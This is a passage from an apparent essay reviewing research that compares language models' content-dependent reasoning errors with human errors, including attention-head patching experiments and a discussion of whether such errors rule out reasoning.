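The models made mistakes similar to people's. Across the 22 combinations of topic and question format, the scores of Gemma 4 12B, the model that best matched people, correlated at 0.89 with human accuracy. Inattention does not explain the human errors very well, because people who got a problem wrong tended to get it wrong again when it was repeated, and they wrote justifications for their answers.

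Studdiford and Lupyan looked for the cause in attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between words. They copied each head's activation from one version of a problem into another. Some heads mattered more when the versions differed in content, such as a painting in place of a mountain, and others when the difference changed the right answer, such as "north" in place of "south". Switching off the content-sensitive heads made the model much less like people, while switching off the structure-sensitive heads had less effect than switching off heads at random.

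This is good evidence that the human-like pattern of answers in these models depends on content. It is weaker evidence about people, whose internal states Studdiford and Lupyan could not manipulate. Two systems can make the same errors for different reasons, and the models had learned from text that people wrote. The most accurate models were also less like people. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90%, and the experiment does not show how it or other closed or very large systems reached their answers.

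Some of the human errors may also be reasonable readings of a very short story. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people said that the coffee would get colder. When it was stew, fewer than 1% did, whereas about half would have been right by guessing. Readers probably assume that the stove is heating the stew, since there is otherwise no reason to mention it. Making that assumption is hardly a failure to reason, even though it depends on content.

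In other experiments, people followed the form of an argument with little regard to its content. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe a 2011 study in which people read short arguments and judged either whether the conclusion followed or whether it was believable. When a valid argument had an absurd conclusion, such as that a feather is heavy, the absurdity hardly affected judgements of whether it followed. But when people had to judge believability, the argument's validity slowed them down and caused mistakes. They seem to have drawn the logical conclusion automatically, even when the task did not call for it.

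Studdiford and Lupyan's results refute the common argument that a system whose mistakes depend on content cannot be reasoning, since people reason and their mistakes depend on content too. Studdiford and Lupyan do not deny that people can reason abstractly, or that language models contain abstract representations. But the fact that people also match patterns does not make a network a reasoner. As Studdiford and Lupyan note, someone who puts Ali on the wrong side of the painting can step back and see the error. The dog classifier has no comparable way to review its answer after calling a leashed sheep a dog.
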